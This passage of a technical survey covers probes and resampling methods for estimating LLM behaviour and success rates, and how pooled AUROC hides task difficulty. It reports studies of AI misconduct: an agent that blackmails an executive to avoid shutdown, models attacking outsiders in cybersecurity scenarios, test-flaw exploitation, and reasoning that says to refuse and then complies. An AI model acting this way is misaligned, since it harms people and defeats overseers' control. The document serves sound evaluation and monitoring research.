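In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict the spread. They gave a Llama model series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations per series. The probes were small neural networks that read the last input token's activations in the final eight layers. For series between −1 and 1, the probes predicted the model's average answer with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the series. They predicted the greedy answer less accurately (0.015).

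To capture the spread, the researchers predicted quantiles, the values below which given shares of the answers fall. For a quantile τ, they penalised a prediction q against each sampled answer y by

max( τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y) )

With τ = 0.95, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is the value with 95% of the answers below it. The predicted distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles closely followed the distance in the samples. The predicted ranges were also well calibrated, though less so on unfamiliar kinds of data.

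This shows that a probe can do more than sort inputs into high and low spread. But the task was narrow, since the model gave a single number as its answer, without reasoning first. The probes also had a lot of training data, with about 66,000 series, or 6.6 million samples, in the largest dataset.

### Predicting success rates

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted the probability that a model will solve a given problem, which is closer to a behaviour rate. They ran Qwen models 50 times per problem and the larger GPT-OSS-20B five times per problem at each of three levels of reasoning effort, and used the share of correct answers as the label. The probe was a linear regression on one activation snapshot from the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts before the model's reply. From a US school mathematics competition, they used 640 problems for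 training, 160 for choosing the layer and other settings, and 2,975 for testing.

They compared the probe with two text-only baselines. One used the words of the problem, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and the other used only the problem's length. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and measured success rates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
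|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Words of the problem | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Length of the problem | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The linear probe beat both text baselines for every model, so the activations contain information that these simple summaries of the text lack. But much of what the probe predicts can also be predicted from the text alone. Similar probes did much better at predicting how difficult the problems were for human students, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

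Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes a model's chance of success harder to predict from its activations. That fits the theory, since longer reasoning allows more computation after the snapshot. But the word-based baseline declined too, and the probe's lead over it stayed between 0.15 and 0.19 at all three effort levels, so part of the probe's decline may come from the labels. GPT-OSS solved 60% of problems by majority vote over five runs at low effort and 84% at high effort, which probably left less variation in success rates to predict.

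### How five runs blur the target

With five runs per problem, the label can take only six values. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has a 59% chance of being labelled 5/5, which is also the label for a problem it always solves. If the true rate is 50%, the label's standard deviation is 22 percentage points with five runs and 7 with fifty.

With labels this noisy, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with five runs per problem, or 0.98 with fifty, if success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If they were spread evenly between 80% and 100%, the limit would fall to 0.40 with five runs but only to 0.81 with fifty. GPT-OSS's success rates at high effort probably vary more than that, so its probe's score of 0.40 is probably below the limit. Still, the scores of the Qwen and GPT-OSS probes are not directly comparable, and it would take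 more runs on the test problems to show how much of the decline is real.

Noise in the training labels does less harm than noise in the test labels, which directly lowers the measured correlation. A regression learns the average label among similar inputs, so errors in the training labels partly cancel out over many problems.

### Why a good ranking is not a good rate

Rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the predictions, so a probe with a perfect score can still give badly wrong rates. Conversely, a predictor that gives every request the average rate is calibrated, because the behaviour occurs as often as predicted overall, but it does not distinguish between requests.

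Predictions with a correlation of 0.64 are also far from a perfect ranking. For roughly bell-shaped data, they put about 73% of random pairs in the right order, compared with about 64% at a correlation of 0.40. Even after ideal rescaling, their errors would have a standard deviation about three quarters as large as that of the rates themselves.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did rescale a second set of probes, which predicted whether a model would succeed under a fixed procedure, such as a majority vote over five answers. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve on a separate set of examples to turn scores into probabilities. They report AUROC for these probes, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the curve normally preserves, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right. For GPT-OSS, AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. A small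 neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so in this case the activations still held some of the missing information, but in a nonlinear form.

Performance on other datasets varied. A probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on one set of mathematics problems, had an AUROC of 0.85 on that set and 0.72 on a set of easier school problems. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.52, so the probe was close to guessing on the second set. Even where a probe's ranking carries over to a new dataset, its probabilities may be inaccurate, because Platt scaling fits them to the success rates in the original data.

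### Choosing between models

A ranking can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five model set-ups and sent each problem to the one with the highest value of

predicted probability of success − λ × expected cost

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort for about 70% less. On 30 problems from a harder competition, it matched the best model for 37% less. A simpler rule that switched between two models saved 17% at about the accuracy of the more expensive one.

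The 70% figure overstates how useful the probes were, because it compares them with high effort, which was expensive. GPT-OSS solved 91.4% of the same problems at medium effort for $11.78, compared with $40.00 at high effort. Choosing between models with the probes solved 92.1% for $12.56. Using medium effort for everything would therefore have achieved most of the saving without a probe.

### Is the probe reading the model or the text?

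A probe can succeed without finding a forecast of the model's behaviour. It might detect the type of question, as in the yes-or-no example, or compute the answer from other information in the activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) examines this problem for paths that a model did not take. Gemma-4-31B chose between two actions that led along different paths through a set of states. Sion tested whether a probe on the activations just before the choice could identify a state on the path not taken.

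The main test counted a success only if the probe was right in both versions of a slightly altered task. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice. In a follow-up, Sion found that a decoder could identify the other path by elimination once it had identified the chosen one. When he removed that clue, accuracy was 52.1%, not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

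Sion draws four conclusions about such evidence. A choice does not reveal the process behind it. Information that a probe can decode may not come from the model actively considering an alternative, and it may not influence what the model does. A probe can also fail even when the information is present. Sion's test concerned what would have followed from another action, not how likely the model was to take it, so it does not contradict the findings that success rates can be predicted.

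For an evaluator who needs only a good estimate, where a probe gets its information matters mainly when the inputs change. A probe that recognises phishing requests by their usual wording could predict refusal rates well on a test set but fail on a phishing request that sounds like routine office work. Text-only baselines and tests on unfamiliar tasks help reveal this weakness.

### The resampling that remains

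Kossen and colleagues trained their entropy probes on up to 2,000 questions with 11 generated answers each, or up to 22,000 answers in total. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran each Qwen model 40,000 times on the 800 competition problems used for training and validation, and almost 149,000 more times on the test problems. A probe works only for the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new model requires new runs.

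Evaluators can reduce the number of runs per input, but not always to one. Each label for an entropy probe requires at least two answers to the same question, because the discrete entropy of one answer is always zero. A probe for a behaviour rate can learn from one outcome on each of many inputs, but checking its predicted rate for an individual input requires running that input repeatedly.

The most serious difficulty is rare behaviour. Suppose an evaluator runs the phishing agent five times on each of 800 requests, and the agent has a 99.99% chance of declining on each run. The expected number of compliant runs among the 4,000 is 0.4, so the probe would probably have no example of compliance to learn from.

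## Do single-episode signals describe the task or the particular run?

A signal from one episode can predict the outcome either because the model usually fails at the task or because this particular run is going badly. Someone deciding whether to stop a run needs to know how that run is going. A behaviour rate is the same for every run of a task, so estimating it requires information about the task instead. Most published accuracy figures mix the two kinds of information, but several studies from 2026 used repeated runs to separate them and found that signals from early in a run mostly reflect the task.

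### Splitting AUROC into two parts

For predicting failure, AUROC is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. Pooled AUROC uses runs of many tasks together, so some pairs come from the same task and the rest from different tasks. If task t has fₜ failed and sₜ successful runs, the share of same-task pairs is

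w = Σ fₜsₜ / (Σ fₜ · Σ sₜ)

and, because AUROC is an average over pairs,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real programming tasks. One agent attempted each task ten times and succeeded on nine attempts at the first task and one at the second. Suppose a score ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 10 failed and 10 successful runs form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The 18 same-task pairs are all ties, and each counts as half a correct ranking, for a total of 9. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

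With more tasks, same-task pairs almost disappear. If each of T tasks has the same number of runs,

w = (1 / T) × (variance within tasks / total variance)

so with 500 tasks w is at most 0.2%. In one of the study's 500-task datasets it was 0.068%. Raising the within-task AUROC there from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add only 0.0003 to the pooled figure if the cross-task part stayed the same. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that with one run per task, the most common design, w is zero. A high pooled AUROC then can't show whether a signal contains any information about the particular run.

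### Coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four public collections of repeated runs, mostly of coding agents. The largest has 80,036 runs of three Llama models on 3,591 tasks. They trained predictors on features of the first few turns, such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions. For comparison, they scored each run by how often the same model failed the same task in its other runs. The table shows the results for the Llama models.

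| Basis of the prediction | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

In the last row, the researchers gave all runs of a task the same score, so the within-task figure has to be 0.5. On a second collection, 67,074 runs of a large Qwen coding model, the predictors' within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two to twenty turns, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

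Activations did little to distinguish runs of the same task by outcome. The researchers fed recorded runs of two open models back through the models and trained probes on snapshots of the activations taken after one to ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The probes readily detected an outcome signal that the researchers planted as a check. For the first model, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but a weak signal of 0.53 could have gone undetected. A baseline that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every point tested, although its within-task AUROC was 0.50.

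*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. Its probes predicted failure in a crafting game with an AUROC of up to 0.86 after a single round. Stopping the runs they predicted would fail saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens, with a target of keeping 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. But each AUROC pools runs from 100 or 200 tasks, so at most 1% of the pairs of failed and successful runs it compares come from the same task. The probes may mainly have recognised tasks that the agents could not do. Stopping runs early saved tokens either way, but if task difficulty explains the saving, skipping those tasks altogether would have saved more.

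Ruan and colleagues used small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and in models of that size some of the signal may be about the particular run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models in another of the collections and found that within-task AUROC fell as models became more capable (a rank correlation of −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because the collection contains only 1,000 same-task pairs. The Llama models showed the same pattern, with 0.636 for the smallest after ten turns and 0.569 for the largest.

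### Mathematics problems

Bulut examined an earlier finding that a probe could predict from the first four tokens whether a reasoning model would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. That study had one run per problem. Bulut rebuilt the probe using a public dataset with 256 answers to each of 128 problems, all from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pooled AUROC was again high, at 0.849. He then compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, for the 22 problems that had enough of both. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527, and it stayed close to chance at all ten positions he tested, up to 512 tokens.

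A probe trained on many problems may miss a run-specific signal that differs from problem to problem, so Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem, a check he had not originally planned. Three of the 22 problems had a strong signal at the fourth token, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of them, the wrong answers were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had sometimes skipped its reasoning. These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect the average, but they show that an uncommon failure can be detected almost immediately if it opens unusually.

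### Token probabilities

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in token probabilities, based on tests of five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One measure of certainty was the gap between the log-probabilities of the most probable and 20th most probable tokens, averaged over the response. It scored the right answer above the wrong one in 80.1% of pairs when the two answers came from different questions, but in only 58.3% when they came from the same question. About 99% of all pairs were of different questions, so the pooled AUROC of 0.799 almost completely hid the weaker result.

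The first 1,000 tokens of a response could be used to rank questions by the model's accuracy about as well as longer stretches could, but information about whether a particular answer was correct was concentrated near the end.

Zhou and colleagues used this to decide how many answers to sample. They generated answers to each question until 32 had shown high certainty in their first 1,000 tokens or the total reached 256. They then took a vote, giving more weight to answers with high certainty over the last 500 tokens. Compared with an unweighted vote over 256 answers to every question, this cut generated tokens by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. The early signal about the question accounted for the entire reduction in tokens, but using it alone lowered accuracy by 0.17 to 0.33 percentage points, depending on the voting rule. The late signal about individual answers added about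 1.1 points.

Part of the early signal only separates extreme cases. When the researchers averaged certainty over all the answers to each question, the averages ranked 74% of question pairs correctly by accuracy. Among questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time, the figure was 67%, and for one Gemma model it was 50%. Certainty may be much better at identifying questions that the model always or never gets right than at distinguishing 40% accuracy from 60%.

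### Signals about the run come late

A run can still contain information about its own outcome. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, also found that ordinary early probes lose most of their accuracy when comparing runs of the same question. On logic puzzles, the average AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.52. But when they trained scorers on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question and applied them to the last phase of the reasoning, the within-question AUROC was 0.61 to 0.94, depending on the model and the benchmark. This is compatible with the other studies because the model has nearly finished by that phase.

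Some researchers test predictors after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first 25%. This can also mislead, because the cutoff reveals the run's final length, which nobody knows until the run ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one published monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Using final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

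### Why stopping a run rarely pays

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested how useful early warnings are in practice, using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, the warnings had a within-task AUROC of about 0.50, so they were no better than chance at separating successful from failed runs of the same task. Training a predictor only on successful and failed runs of the same task did not change this, and neither did fine-tuning a small language model for the purpose. Yet in 88% of the runs in the main dataset that were still active at that point, the agent had already run tests, and in a third it had edited code.

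They then simulated restarting the half of the runs with the worst scores, with a combined limit of 75,000 tokens for both attempts. In the main dataset, agents that continued without restarting solved 46.2% of tasks, compared with 41.5% when restarts were chosen by score and 42.0% when the same number were chosen at random. In two other datasets, restarting by score did better than restarting at random, by up to 2 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain came from which tasks were restarted, not from picking out the worse attempts at a given task. Continuing used fewer tokens and solved more tasks in 216 of the 224 set-ups.

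The agreement between these studies is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because Srinivasan and colleagues' main dataset is the same 67,074 Qwen runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, and the two papers share an author. Bulut's work is independent and covers a different kind of task.

Bulut also cut off the reasoning of two small models at various points on 89 problems, sampled continuations, and compared them with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. An exact comparison was possible in nine cases where a long stretch of reasoning had brought a model close to a solution, and continuing did better in all nine. But only one of the 178 problem-model pairs met both of his criteria, that the earlier reasoning gave a large advantage over a fresh attempt and that a moderately longer fresh attempt could not replace it. In most cases, the earlier reasoning saved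 tokens without making new solutions possible. So a continuation rate measured under a token limit may rise during a run only because the remaining work now fits within the limit.

To test how accurate a warning would have to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of different quality after five turns of one model's runs. Stopping runs increased the number of solved tasks only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. On another dataset, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

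### What this means for estimating a rate

These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to stop bad runs, but much less so for an evaluator who wants to estimate a behaviour rate. The rate depends on the task, the model and its settings, so a perfect estimate would be the same for every run of a task, and any difference between runs is error. The within-task AUROC of a perfect estimate would therefore be exactly 0.5. If the phishing agent declines, the evaluator wants the same score as if it had happened to comply.

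The evaluator should therefore take a snapshot early. In Bulut's data, the probe's pooled AUROC fell from 0.849 at the fourth token to 0.586 at the sixteenth and about 0.55 from the thirty-second onward. He suggests that the probe was detecting information from the problem statement that fades as the model writes. At the last token of the input, the model has not yet sampled any tokens, so chance has had no effect.

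Pooled AUROC is still a poor measure of how good a rate estimate is, because its highest possible value depends on how the rates vary across tasks. If all tasks have the same rate, even perfect knowledge of the rates gives 0.5. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives 0.83, and if every rate is either 0 or 1, it gives 1. An AUROC of 0.8 could therefore be nearly perfect on one benchmark and mediocre on another. One way to estimate the ceiling is to score each run by the results of the other runs of its task. This gave 0.981 on Bulut's problems, compared with the probe's 0.849, and 0.974 for the Qwen coding runs, compared with about 0.66 for predictions from the early turns. So the early signals mostly concern the task, but they contain only part of the information about it.

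An evaluator with a complete episode also has a simpler predictor, the outcome. If r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task, using one outcome to predict the other gives a pooled AUROC of

(1 + r) / 2

Srinivasan and colleagues report r between 0.71 and 0.82 on their four datasets, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. Their predictor, which used a description of the task and the first 20,000 tokens, reached 0.61 on the main dataset. Bulut found an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers by scoring each answer on whether the other answers to the same problem were right. For 92% of the problems, he had only one other answer to use. A single success or failure leaves a task's success rate very uncertain, but it ranks tasks well when their rates differ as much as they do here. A probe applied to a finished episode has to add information beyond that outcome.

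### Does the signal add anything to the text?

If a score mostly describes the task, the evaluator might get the same information by reading the task. The evidence is mixed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure using only the task's text and the software project's name, with a pooled AUROC of 0.60 for the Llama runs and 0.62 for the Qwen runs. Predictions from the early turns were slightly better. On the collection with 17 models, predictions from difficulty and subject labels written by the benchmark's designers reached 0.83, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors that used the runs.

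Bulut specified a test in advance. His baseline predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, using a problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple statistics of its text and the model's name. Adding 15 measures of the model's uncertainty and activations over the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The test used 33 runs, too few to show whether the added measures improve prediction.

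The best evidence for activations is that Lugoloobi and colleagues' success-rate probes clearly beat a simple baseline based on the words of the problem. A strong language model judging each problem's difficulty would be a stronger baseline.

### This model's rate or general difficulty?

A signal can also reflect a task's general difficulty rather than anything specific to the model. Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. The success rates of the two open models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed had a correlation of 0.86 across 500 shared tasks. A probe that detected only general difficulty would correlate well with either model's rates, and an evaluator could get the same ranking of tasks from another model's published results without access to activations.

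Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested this with seven recent models on 500 software issues. Their difficulty score, the share of 16 other models that failed an issue, had a pooled AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the first 20 steps of a run reached about 0.62. Adding the predictors' output to the difficulty score and the model's name barely changed the AUROC. Each model attempted each issue only once, and the predictors used only text, so the result does not rule out a useful signal in the activations.

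In a separate dataset with repeated runs of two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to the issue, 42% to chance between runs and 4.6% to one model being better suited to a particular issue. For coding tasks, a model-specific signal can therefore explain little once the evaluator knows the issue's difficulty and the model's overall ability. This makes success rates easier to guess, but it makes these tasks a poor test of whether a probe has found anything specific to the model.

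### From task success to misconduct

All of these studies predicted whether a model would complete a task or answer correctly. Misconduct may behave differently, because it is much less consistent across models. In UK AISI's 100 cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' rates predicted a model's own rate of exploiting flaws in tests very well, but did not predict its rate of one kind of policy violation at all. General difficulty explains much about success, but it has no obvious counterpart for misconduct. A probe for misconduct would have to detect something about the particular model, which the coding studies could hardly test.

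The observed outcome may also be less informative about misbehaviour than about success on coding tasks. How informative it is depends on r, which is high for coding tasks because an agent nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others. If a model misbehaves in about a tenth of runs whatever the scenario, r is close to zero, and a single bad run gives almost no information about which scenarios are worst.

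A direct test would be to run many scenarios several times each, compute the score from one run of each scenario, and compare it with the share of the other runs that show the behaviour. Leaving out the scored run prevents chance features of that run from making the score look predictive. The score should also beat a prediction based on the scenario's text, other models' rates and the outcome of the scored run. UK AISI's 100 scenarios with five runs each roughly fit this design, though the four other runs per scenario would measure each rate only coarsely. Even if the true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfect estimate of them would have a correlation of only about 0.82 with the measured rates.

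## When during an episode does the outcome become settled?

A snapshot taken partway through an episode can at best show the continuation rate from that point, which must reach 0 or 1 by the end. Suppose the phishing agent starts by writing an assessment of a certain request, and complies with the request in 30% of runs. In half the runs it calls the request an attack and then always declines. In the rest it calls it a possible security test and then complies 60% of the time. An evaluator who could read the continuation rate exactly would get 0.3 before the assessment, 0 or 0.6 after it, and 0 or 1 once the agent has decided.

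A late snapshot therefore hides variability, as did UK AISI's replays, which started when the attack was already prepared.

### Resampling from successive points

To find out when an outcome becomes settled, researchers resample from many points along the same episode. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) did this token by token to look for "forking tokens", single tokens where picking a probable alternative would lead to a very different outcome.

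1. Generate one response, the base path, and record up to ten tokens at each position that had a probability of at least 5%.
2. For each position and each of these tokens, keep the base path up to that position, insert the token and sample 30 completions.
3. Have a second model extract the final answer from each completion.
4. Average the answers at each position, giving more weight to the more probable tokens.

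The result is an estimated continuation rate for every possible answer at every token. These estimates are approximate because they leave out improbable tokens and because the formula weights each completion by its probability, even though sampling already produces probable completions more often.

To test for sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues calculated how far the distribution of answers at each token was from the distribution at the start. They fitted straight segments to these distances, allowing breaks at any token, and counted a response as having a change point if the probability of at least one break was above 90%.

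The test was applied to GPT-3.5's responses to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. It detected a change point in 63% of responses for joining the last letters of four names, 43% for general-knowledge questions, and 27 to 32% for three sets of mathematics and multi-step factual questions. The share was 7% for short stories and 0% for simple coin-flip puzzles. In most responses without a change point, one outcome was highly likely throughout.

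One question required the model to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model began to write "Mia Sara". When resampled from that point on, it almost always gave that wrong answer. Its confidence in the answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. Other shifts in the likely outcome happened at tokens that look unimportant. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

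The method took about a million tokens per response, or $2 at GPT-3.5's price, and would be impractical for agents with long runs.

### Sudden and gradual decisions

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled from each sentence of a model's reasoning instead of each token, which reduced the number of starting points. In their main test, an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail the executive responsible. For each of four open models, they took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 completions per sentence.

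Models often restated an idea after the researchers removed it, so the researchers looked at completions in which the idea never came back. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had a larger effect.

The researchers selected all 80 texts because they ended in blackmail. That suits a study of what leads to blackmail, but it distorts estimates of when the decision is made. The share of continuations that end in blackmail has to reach 1 by the end of each selected text, so on average it rises, whereas across unselected runs it would on average stay level.

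In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, using prompts to which it answered yes about 46% of the time. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé without selecting them by outcome, resampled once from every sentence, and pooled sentences with similar content. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified noticeably lowered the chance of an interview. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier text had already determined it. So a sentence or a snapshot can predict the outcome almost perfectly even when earlier text settled it.

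Decisions can also build up gradually. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor favoured answer B. For each of 40 questions, they chose one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied successively longer parts of it into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 completions from each point. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose little by little, with no single sentence responsible for the increase.

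### Why a forced answer is a different measurement

Sampling 100 completions from every sentence takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead stop the reasoning at each point and force the model to answer immediately. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used this method with three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence in the answer usually jumped at one sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning tokens for a Gemma model and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. In most settings, probes on the activations detected the jump within two sentences in more than 90% of texts.

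The sample over-represents large jumps in confidence, because Scalena and colleagues kept only reasoning texts that raised confidence in the correct answer by at least 50 percentage points and dropped problems that the model could solve without reasoning.

A forced answer also measures something other than the continuation rate. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem, but only after 20 lines of working. Its continuation rate is 100% from the first token, yet a forced answer will be wrong until the working is nearly done. The jump in confidence then shows when the model finished the calculation, although the outcome was settled from the start.

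In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) found 379 points where a small DeepSeek model would give the correct answer to a mathematics problem if stopped, and sampled four continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

At 90 of these points, they inserted a false correction, a sentence saying that the model had made an error and that some wrong answer was correct. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. An evaluator relying on forced answers would have concluded that the false correction would make most of these runs end in a wrong answer.

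In the same data, a single observed failure was very informative. At 12 of the 379 points, the original run went on to give a wrong answer. Fresh continuations from those points kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the other points. One failure could identify unusual points because continuations from almost all the others kept the correct answer close to 100% of the time.

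Forced answers from agents show a more gradual pattern. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the average probability of the action the agent eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead defines commitment by the probabilities of the model's possible answers at each point, and only then tests whether a probe can recover it from activations. This keeps the definition of commitment independent of any related information the probe picks up.

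### Can activations replace the resampling?

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried to predict the results of the forking-paths method from activations, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and ten algebra questions. At each token of a response, they used a linear probe on one activation snapshot to predict the distribution of final answers over resamples from that token.

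The probe's score is its KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and measured distributions match. The probe that read Llama's activations scored 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. A probe that read the activations of a different model, Gemma, processing the same text scored 0.19. Most of the predictable information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's own activations seemed to add some. However, the Gemma model was smaller, so part of the difference may be because it represented the text less well.

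A larger weakness is that Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out tokens, not on new questions or new runs. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar activations and nearly the same distribution of answers, so a probe can do well by interpolating between tokens it has seen. The result shows that activations vary with the continuation rate within these responses, but it doesn't show that a probe could estimate the rate in a new episode.

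They also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer by adding a vector to its activations. This worked best while that answer was still fairly likely. In their main example, the success rate fell to nearly zero at the token where the model switched to another answer. The correlation between the success rate and the answer's probability averaged 0.64 over four examples. Steering could therefore be another way to estimate whether an outcome is settled, but it also requires sampling.

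### Predicting whether the final answer will be safe

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether probes could predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response to a harmful request would be safe, which usually meant a refusal. They used open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each reasoning text after every sentence, generated a response from each cut and labelled it with the benchmark's evaluator. For one model and 313 requests, this produced 10,263 examples.

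The probe was a logistic regression on the activation snapshot at the end of a sentence. The table compares it with monitors that read the reasoning text of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The score is F1 (maximum 100), which combines the share of "safe" predictions that are right with the share of safe responses that the monitor finds.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
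| Random guessing at the base rate | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| Text classifier trained on the task | 44 | 32 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 51 | 55 |
| Benchmark's harmfulness classifier | 52 | 52 | 59 |
| Linear probe | 69 | 71 | 74 |

The reasoning text was often misleading. In one example, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then answered anyway. Seven graduate students who read 60 texts also did worse than the probe, and those who had first studied labelled examples did slightly worse than those who had not.

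The probe's advantage was less clear for some other models. On a Llama-based model, the probe had a higher F1 than the best text monitor (58 versus 52) but a lower area under the precision-recall curve (54 versus 61), a measure that does not depend on a single cut-off.

Chan and colleagues tested whether probes could predict a model's final response before it finished reasoning. They used probes trained to predict the response that came immediately after the reasoning read so far. F1 for predicting the final response was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. These probes did better than ones trained specifically to predict the final response early.

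The evaluation does not distinguish information in the prompt from information about how the run was going. The researchers tested the probes on requests absent from training, so the probes had not memorised which requests the model refuses. But the number of examples matches a single reasoning text per request, cut at about 33 places, so there were no independent runs of the same request to compare. The F1 of 50 before any reasoning can only come from the request. The later improvement may reflect how the run was going, or only that the model had written more about what kind of request it was. Several reasoning texts per request and a within-task AUROC would distinguish these explanations.

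For someone estimating the behaviour rate, the score before reasoning is the relevant one, and it was the probe's weakest result.

### What the squared changes add up to

The continuation rate has a property that links its movement during an episode to the behaviour rate. Let qₜ be the continuation rate after t steps. At the start, q₀ is the behaviour rate p. At the end, q_T is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. At each step, the current rate is the average of the possible rates one step later:

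E[qₜ₊₁ | the first t steps] = qₜ

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Its next change is zero on average, because the current rate is already an average over everything that may follow. Zhou, Rong and Lin point out that this is true whether further reasoning tends to help or harm the model.

The square of one change can be written as

(qₜ₊₁ − qₜ)² = qₜ₊₁² − qₜ² − 2qₜ(qₜ₊₁ − qₜ)

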